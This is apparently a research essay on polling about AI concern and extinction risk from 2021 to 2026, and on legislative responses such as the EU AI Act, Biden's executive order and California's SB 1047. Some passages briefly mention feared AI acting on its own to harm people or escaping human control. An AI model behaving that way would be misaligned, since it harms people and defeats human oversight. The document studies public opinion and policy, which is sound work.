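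In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose once, by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as people became familiar with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the extinction warnings made the news. Pew used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so a change of wording cannot explain the rise, although its 2021 question had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Changes since 2023 have been too small to distinguish from sampling error, which was plus or minus 1.8 points in 2026.

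Concern was 52% in 2023 and again in 2026, when belief in AI's progress recovered. A cry-wolf effect should have kept the 2026 figure lower. Concern was still 51% in the 2024 survey, which Pew began six days after Fortune reported that generative AI was falling out of favor.

Surveys outside the United States fit the same pattern. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39% agreed in late 2021, 52% in mid-2023 and 50% in 2024. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62% in the winter of 2022–23 to 72% in late 2024, about two years after the excitement about ChatGPT began.

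One explanation is that the warners kept their credibility. Another is that most people never shared the mood swings of investors and researchers, and so had little to be disillusioned about. A YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, provides good evidence for the second explanation. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks now, and how it will compare in ten years. About 34% thought AI was already better at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. The increase was larger for driving, from 14% to 22%, but the figure for translation fell slightly, from 47% to 45%.

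The Pew series is a weaker test than it looks of the cry-wolf hypothesis, which is about people who believed a warning and then felt let down. People who expect so little of the next ten years can't have been very disappointed by GPT-5. The series does count against a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which uneventful years alone make everyone less worried.

### Young and middle-aged adults

The total held steady, but changes within it partly cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

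| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern about AI among adults under 30 has risen 16 points since 2024. Jobs are probably part of the reason, because the share of this group who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73% in the same period. Their concern grew as AI improved, even while commentators were writing about a stall.

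Among people aged 50 to 64, by contrast, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. This is the closest thing to a cry-wolf pattern in Pew's data, since concern did not recover with the new boom. About a fifth of this age group in 2026 had been in their forties in 2023, but that turnover could explain only two or three of the twelve points. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the movement was towards mixed feelings.

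Lost trust in warnings is a doubtful explanation even here. In 2026, 72% of the 50-to-64 group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up slightly from 69% two years earlier, so belief in at least one prominent warning had not declined among them. Some may have got used to AI, but that cannot be the full explanation, because adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and the youngest of them grew more concerned.

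### Fear of extinction

Pew asks about AI in daily life and doesn't mention catastrophe. In its 2023 survey, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group, at 42%, compared with 61% of people aged 65 and over. But when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in April that year, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, twice the share of people 65 and over. General unease about AI and belief in the extinction warning were evidently distinct, and largely held by different people.

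YouGov has since repeated its question about how concerned people are that AI might wipe out humanity. The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported on the survey, and both 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

Unlike general unease, fear of extinction fell ten points after the first boom. By mid-2025 it had recovered to within three points of its earlier level, a gap within the margin of error. People changing their minds about how fast AI was advancing would produce this pattern, but so could boredom or less news coverage. A lasting loss of trust would have kept the mid-2025 figure down.

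According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Neither group was noticeably less worried than in the first boom. Both had lived through the same three uneventful years, so politics or the choice of news source probably caused the split. President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, which may have kept concern among conservatives from rising.

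These figures are less reliable than Pew's because YouGov samples people who signed up to take surveys, then weights their answers to match the population. In YouGov's first poll in April 2023, of 20,810 adults, the question followed another that quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. To check, YouGov then polled 1,000 adult citizens without that introduction. The second poll listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%.

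Even so, naming a danger seems to make people more worried about it. In the second poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 43% were concerned about it ending at all, even though anyone with the first concern should also have the second. The same effect may inflate the figure for AI, but it would do so every year, so it should not distort the trend much.

### The months after GPT-5

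Pew asked its question in June 2025 and did not ask it again until June 2026. If concern had dropped in the autumn of 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed people, and recovered by spring, Pew's results would not show it. Three other pollsters also have results from before and after that autumn.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: effects of AI on society will be negative | 47% (June 2025) | 46% (March–April 2026) |
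| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |

None of the three found a clear drop in concern. YouGov's figure fell by one point, well within its margin of error of about four, and the other two rose. The most striking result is the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is hard to attribute to chance in a poll that called randomly generated phone numbers. But Quinnipiac took its first reading in April and its second eleven months later, so the rise may have come before GPT-5 or in early 2026.

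Gallup's series with Bentley University goes back further. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. As with YouGov's extinction question, concern eased after the first boom and then returned to about its earlier level. Pew's question allowed people to weigh concern against excitement, which may be why its results didn't show this change, though nobody has shown this.

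A few polls taken during the disillusionment each measured opinion only once. On 14–16 August 2025, a week after GPT-5's release, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI came fifth with 16%, well behind nuclear war at 55%. Around the start of October, half of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the pause letter, said advanced AI was very likely to cause humanity significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That wording encourages agreement because it specifies that proper safeguards are missing.

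YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults online for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October. Android Central (2025) reported the poll under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% also thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". If both results are accurate, at least one adult in ten agreed with both statements. Some may believe that AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence. More likely, many people will call almost any scenario likely when asked about it on its own. The poll is therefore good evidence that fear of AI persisted after GPT-5, but it does not reliably measure how many people held a settled belief in extinction.

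### The polls of autumn 2026

In a three-week period in September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, several pollsters asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Politico commissioned one of the polls from the London firm Public First. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

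CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too quickly" when the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the speed of AI development. In a second Quinnipiac poll, published under the same title as its March poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about human survival.

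| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | US public | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel | 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |
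| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" |

These figures and the October 2025 poll don't show that fear rose from about half to nearly three-quarters, because people can be concerned that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology", rather than AI specifically, would end the human race. That figure doesn't belong in the AI series either, because respondents might have had nuclear weapons in mind.

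Quinnipiac repeated one question from March. The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life went from 55% to 53%, despite new models and a burst of alarming news in between. Most people seem to have made up their minds about AI in their own lives by the spring, and September's warnings did not change them.

Support for pausing AI development depends partly on which answers a poll offers. When Politico's pollster offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that people preferred slowing to stopping. Many people who choose a pause when given two options would probably accept a slowdown instead.

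Hearing arguments for and against a pause in AI development may change support for it only slightly. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question quoted the fears of those who signed the open letter calling for the pause, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

### Opt-in panels and random samples

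Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random sampling. In each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but far fewer answered positively when they could choose a middle option. The positive share was 9% in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle option, and 34% in Quinnipiac's March poll, which did not.

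Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give very biased results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did. If Politico's online poll used an opt-in panel, its figure of 17% may overstate how many people would choose its most extreme answer, that AI was "almost certain" to be capable of destroying humanity.

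Two polls of registered voters in 2026 gave opposite results. NBC News found that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one, according to The Washington Times (2026). A few months later, the polling firm HarrisX found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable, as Barrab (2026) reports in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, and people who have to choose may lean towards a useful product. Public opinion very probably did not reverse between March and July, because no repeated survey recorded such a change.

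### Belief in the message and distrust of the messenger

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were worried about human survival. Since these shares add up to 147%, at least 47% must have been both distrustful and worried.

People who distrust the head of an AI company may think the warnings are false, which makes the danger seem smaller, or expect the company to behave recklessly, which makes it seem larger. The second kind of distrust can coexist with public concern, even though a distrusted adviser persuades nobody in Morris's model of advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind was common. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

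Politico's pollster asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, which is the closest any of these polls came to asking whether AI warnings are exaggerated. About half of Americans thought these leaders were sincere, and only 26% thought they were marketing their products. Serazio's view that the warnings are a sales pitch is therefore a minority one among the public, though it may be common among commentators. Quinnipiac found that just 24% of adults trust these leaders. Together, the two polls suggest that roughly a quarter of the country or more do not trust AI leaders but still consider their warnings sincere, though this estimate is rough because the polls used different methods.

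People can believe that someone is sincere without believing that they are right. The British swine flu surveys measured the second belief more directly, with a weekly question on whether "too much fuss" was being made. No pollster seems to have asked a similar question about AI repeatedly, although it would be the most useful one for detecting a cry-wolf effect.

Low trust on a single date is not evidence of such an effect either, because the effect is a fall in trust. The few available trends show little decline. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, however, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from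 62% in 2024. These questions measured trust in competence and good behaviour, not whether people still believe scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who warn about AI without running a company.

### Support for rules, and how much people care

Most Americans want AI regulated, whatever they think of the people warning about it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Demand for regulation was already strong before that month's warnings. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, and in a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little.

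This support may not depend on fear of catastrophe. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people backed six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If the same holds for the wider public, repeated failed predictions of extinction could lead people to dismiss the next one without reducing their support for regulation. A boom would also be less necessary for winning public approval of AI rules. That approval existed in the quieter months of early 2026 as well as during the alarm of September, so if policy windows open only briefly, something other than approval must be opening them.

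People's priorities are a likelier explanation. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely put other issues first.

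Some of them may have thought nothing could be done, or expected extinction to be centuries away. Others probably gave an answer that had little influence on the rest of their thinking. The poll was also taken three months before the September warnings, so it could not measure their effect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in that month's AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents were rating goals for AI policy, and did not have to weigh AI against the price of food.

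Voters who care about AI risk can't easily tell which party to reward. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Most voters also thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A legislator who ignored AI risk in mid-2026 was out of step with most of the public, but had little reason to expect to lose many votes over it.

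## Political attention and lawmaking after model releases, 2022 to early 2025

American voters rarely rank AI as their top issue, but their legislators gave it much more time after ChatGPT appeared. Eighteen witnesses testified at congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. Nearly all of the 2022 hearings took place before ChatGPT's release, which came a month before the end of that year.

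### Counting attention and laws

Congress had been paying more attention to AI for years, but the number of witnesses who testified about it in 2023, 131, was far above the trend. Five had testified in 2017, and growth at the average rate from 2017 to 2022 would have brought the number to about 23 in 2023.

Other measures show less of a break after ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* found that mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and research reports for Congress more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the 2019–20 Congress. After ChatGPT, mentions in committee reports rose by 84% from the 2021–22 Congress to the 2023–24 Congress, reaching 136. The two counts cover different documents, but the earlier rise, which no famous chatbot had prompted, was steeper.

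Attention also grew outside the United States. Mentions of AI in the world's legislatures rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The institute then changed its method, so the lower figures in the table below do not continue this series. Most of them come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). A dash means no comparable figure exists.

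| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, in 75 countries and territories | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | – | 171 | 221 | – |
| AI laws passed by US states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| US federal regulations on AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| National AI laws, in 116 countries and territories | Over 40 | 30 | 40 | – |

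Countries passed fewer national AI laws in 2023 than in 2022, although the number should have jumped if booms led quickly to laws. American states passed more than twice as many AI laws in 2024 as in 2023, while enthusiasm for generative AI was cooling, and still more in 2025. A delay of about a year is natural because legislators have to draft and debate bills, but it makes it hard to tell which laws a boom produced and which were coming anyway. The attention led to very little legislation in Congress, where four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024 passed.

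The totals also mix very different laws. Stanford HAI searches for laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence", so its 2024 count includes a Massachusetts law that spends $1.26 billion on the state's information technology, including $25 million for AI. Its 2025 count includes a Montana law that limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers and AI. The number of federal regulations hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even though the new ones included President Trump's order to remove rules made by the previous administration.

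Many of the laws that restrict AI concern deepfakes. Five states had laws against deceptive election deepfakes before 2024, and twelve more passed them that year. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours. These laws address harm that already has identifiable victims, so legislators could vote for them without taking a view on whether AI might one day escape human control.

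### Officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on how ChatGPT affected officials' opinions comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares 524 elected county, city and township officials surveyed in spring 2022 with 504 surveyed in May and June 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
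| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times the margin of error for samples of this size, so chance is a poor explanation. A different mix of parties cannot explain the rise either, because support grew in both parties. But each survey drew its own sample, so the surveys did not measure how many individual officials changed their minds. Officials who worried about AI may have become more willing to answer questions about it. This could produce a large rise even if no official changed position. If true support had stayed at 56% but supporters of regulation had become twice as likely as everyone else to respond by 2023, the second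 survey would have found 72% support.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's release. The discussion on Twitter became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their opinions. People whose work relied on programming or mathematics tended to comment early and favourably, and those who wrote for a living joined later with more doubts.

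Only a large change in who responded could explain the whole rise among local officials, so many of them probably did become more favourable to regulation. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, though Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out others. The second survey also coincided with the extinction statement and the first Senate hearing on AI oversight, when alarm was at its height, and no third survey was done to check whether the change lasted. Agreeing with the idea of regulation committed these officials to little. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

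### Who defined the problem

Attention to AI can grow without a similar growth in attention to catastrophic risk. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, collected 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. The pieces became much more frequent from January 2023, and most of the increase in writing about risk concerned near-term problems, such as unreliable facial recognition. Only eleven pieces were mainly about long-term or existential risk. Eight of these had only academics as authors, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven. Politicians wrote none of them, and most of the pieces politicians did write did not make risk a central argument.

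This is a small sample from one country, and Swedish politicians may have discussed the subject elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a boom can put AI on the agenda without persuading politicians to take up the most serious warnings. In Kingdon's theory, advocates must connect a problem to a proposal, and few Swedish politicians were doing so publicly for existential risk.

Senators heard warnings about AI risk directly at six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026) studied the hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that industry witnesses repeatedly made three claims that senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must develop it in keeping with American values. Witnesses often described the benefits as possible rather than certain, but senators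 tended to drop the qualification. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of pausing AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese systems would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

Leach argues that these beliefs discouraged senators from considering real limits on AI companies. The quotations show that senators and executives shared the beliefs, but not that senators learned them from executives. Blumenthal is also an important counterexample, because he considered a pause unrealistic but was still willing to propose strict rules. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models. Sam Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing. Congress did not enact the proposal.

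Industry's share of the witnesses on AI also grew in Congress as a whole, from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%, according to Stanford HAI. Legislators who want to understand a new model have good reason to ask the company that built it, but they then hear more from people who would bear the cost of regulation.

### Five decisions and how long they lasted

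| Decision | Date | Time since ChatGPT's release | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Senate hearing on AI oversight | 16 May 2023 | 5½ months | More hearings, but no broad law on AI safety by early 2025 |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 11 months | More summits, with less emphasis on safety by early 2025 |
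| EU agreement on the AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 12 months | Rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 |
| Veto of California's SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | 22 months | California passed a narrower law a year later |

Congress held a prominent hearing on AI soon after ChatGPT's release, but did not follow it with major legislation. In late 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of private forums on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. The plan was less definite about restricting AI, and mostly left rules on risk to the Senate's committees.

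President Biden used an executive order to regulate AI without Congress. The order required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed agencies to work on privacy, civil rights and watermarks for AI-generated content. A later president could also revoke it without Congress, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Three days later, he issued another order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and directed agencies to undo conflicting measures.

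The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, saying Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It did not argue that warnings about AI had failed to come true. The repeal is therefore good evidence that a measure adopted in a boom may not survive a change of government, but weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, and it was held at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was easier to sign because it imposed no obligations.

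The summit's more useful result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced models. Britain and the United States both set one up, and other countries followed. In November 2024, a joint network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, began with over $11 million for research.

The EU AI Act is the strongest case of a boom affecting binding law, although work on it was well under way before ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments had started to add some before ChatGPT's release. The version they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, had a section on general-purpose AI, but it left the Commission to decide later what companies would have to do.

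After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added specific duties to its version of the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties that November and wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Mistral, a French company founded earlier that year, also lobbied against strict rules. The boom had therefore increased demand for regulation and also created a national champion with a reason to oppose it. Under the final compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

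Europe would probably have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, but with vaguer duties for the models that worry people most. Kingdon's theory predicts this, since a bill and its specialists were ready when the policy window opened. The model duties, which the boom strengthened, have so far fared better than the rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission designed before the boom. The model duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission left them largely intact when it proposed to streamline the act that November. It proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

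California's SB 1047 was the most direct attempt to turn warnings of catastrophe into American law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or similar disasters, take precautions, and be able to shut them down. The state's attorney general could have sued companies over harm.

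Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, so that summer's cooler mood about AI evidently did not stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, even though OpenAI had released o1, a fresh advance in AI, 17 days earlier. In his veto message, Newsom treated the warning as reasonable and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the remedy, saying that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them in risky ways, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He may also have had reasons he did not state, since many technology companies and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed the bill.

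### Was the window too small?

In December 2024, between Trump's election and inauguration, the policy specialist Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that ChatGPT had opened a policy window, but one too small for safety advocates' ambitions. They tried to pass binding rules against dangers that mostly did not exist yet, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or that escapes its users' control. Leicht accepts that these dangers are real but objects to the timing of the advocates' efforts.

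Leicht's argument includes a version of the cry-wolf hypothesis. To win support for strict rules, advocates have to describe frightening scenarios. They usually add that any one scenario is unlikely, but busy officials and journalists remember the scenario and forget the qualification. When the scenario does not happen, officials may disbelieve a later, better-supported warning. Leicht says this had already begun with biological weapons. Some decision-makers left meetings believing the danger was urgent, and safety advocates lost credibility when tests suggested that the models of the time offered little help with such weapons.

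Leicht's other objections would hold even if officials trusted every warning. Rules against future harm impose paperwork and costs immediately, while their benefits come later and may be invisible. Advocates also need allies, who bring their own opponents. For example, support from Hollywood's actors' union made it easier for opponents of SB 1047 to present the bill as a selfish attempt to slow AI down. Leicht predicted that the companies and academics who had organised against SB 1047 would be quicker and more effective the next time.

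He thinks governments should have used the window mainly to build safety institutes. These attracted little opposition and could acquire expertise and a reputation before the next window opened. People might then believe a warning from an official body with a good record.

Some of this soon proved correct. Leicht had written that Biden's order was in danger, and Trump revoked it seven weeks later. Opponents of state regulation were indeed well organised in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate later removed.

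California fits Leicht's account less well. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In a June 2025 report, they warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The narrower law that followed kept some of the failed bill's aims. Perhaps a modest bill would have passed in 2024 if nobody had proposed the ambitious one. It is at least as likely that legislators learned about the subject from the fight over SB 1047, and that the second bill looked moderate by comparison. Leicht also doubted that Europe's rules would have much reach. The delay to the high-risk rules supports him, but the duties on general-purpose models survived.

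The AI safety institutes proved less secure than hoped. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, though it remained well funded and kept testing models. No statute specifically protected the American institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, but each had to adapt to its government's priorities.

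Leicht's evidence that safety advocates lost credibility is the weakest part of the case. He relies on his knowledge of policy circles and gives no measure of how far officials trusted the advocates before and after the warnings. The most important defeats have other explanations, since a new president revoked the executive order and Newsom publicly accepted the warning behind SB 1047 when he vetoed it. His example of biological weapons also looks weaker in hindsight. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Officials who had decided a year earlier that the danger was exaggerated would have been right about the models they knew, but they would not have been justified in relaxing for long.

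Whether advocates should have waited depends on what they expected to happen next. Leicht assumes that AI will become dangerous gradually and cause some medium-sized harm first, which would create a better opportunity. He concedes that his argument is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly. Someone who thought 2023 might be the only chance should have pushed harder. Even on Leicht's assumption, waiting can mean missing a good opportunity. The EU's negotiators could add duties for general-purpose models in 2023 because the act was still open for amendment, and they might have waited years for an equally suitable bill.

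### DeepSeek and the Paris summit

The next surge of belief in AI did not help the people who wanted more regulation. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, by coincidence the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Many American officials had assumed that US export restrictions on advanced chips were keeping Chinese laboratories well behind, but R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests only a few months after o1's release. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

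A safety advocate could instead have concluded from R1 that if a small company could build a powerful model cheaply and give it away, dangerous abilities might spread faster than governments had expected, and no one could recall a model once people had copied it. But R1 also weakened the case for restraint by any one country. The United States would risk less by pausing if its nearest rival were two years behind than if the rival were only a few months behind. R1 therefore made both parts of the cost–loss ratio seem larger: the loss that a warning describes and the cost of acting on it. Greater belief in AI's power did not have to mean greater support for precautions.

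After R1, governments imposed restrictions mostly on DeepSeek itself. Texas and Australia banned its app from government devices within about two weeks, citing security, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices. Hawley, who in 2023 had wanted to license advanced models, introduced a bill to cut off American AI research and investment from China. These measures reflected concern about AI in Chinese hands and would not have slowed American companies.

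World leaders met for a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, three weeks after R1's release. Two weeks before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts had warned about the risks of AI in a safety report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. President Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across Europe. The same week, the Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

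According to Stanford HAI, sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance objected to excessive regulation, whereas the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some safety researchers similarly disliked the declaration because it said little about the catastrophic risks that had dominated the Bletchley summit.

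DeepSeek was only one cause of this change of direction. France had been planning an "AI Action Summit" with a broader, more commercial agenda since 2024. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order months before R1 was released, and senators had been talking about competition with China since the 2023 hearings. R1 gave people who already wanted to race a vivid new argument. Baumgartner and Jones's distinction between waves of enthusiasm and waves of criticism applies here, because the 2023 boom came with prominent calls for caution, while the early 2025 boom came with news that a rival was catching up.

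Even some people who had warned about AI risk responded to DeepSeek's R1 by calling for a stronger American lead. In an essay published days after Nvidia's shares fell, Dario Amodei argued that R1 made controls on chip exports to China more important because democracies needed to stay ahead, which he thought would make the world safer. Export controls can slow a rival, but they do not limit what the leading American companies build at home.

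## From the GPT-5 disappointment to the warnings of 2026

Six months after the Paris summit, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people who followed AI soon decided that progress was stalling. By the autumn of 2026 belief in rapid progress had returned, along with some of the gravest warnings yet from inside AI companies. The sixteen months from August 2025 to early December 2026 therefore cover a whole cycle, and many of the same officials, companies and commentators were involved at its start and its end.

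### The launch of GPT-5

Sam Altman had raised expectations for months. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Just before GPT-5 launched on 7 August, he posted a still from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*, and the post got almost six million views. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

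Users were posting the model's mistakes within hours. Marcus collected many of them in *GPT-5*. The model struggled to follow the rules of chess and muddled the parts of objects in its pictures. Programmers also criticized a physics demonstration from the launch. About 3,000 people signed a petition to get an older model back, and OpenAI restored it. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

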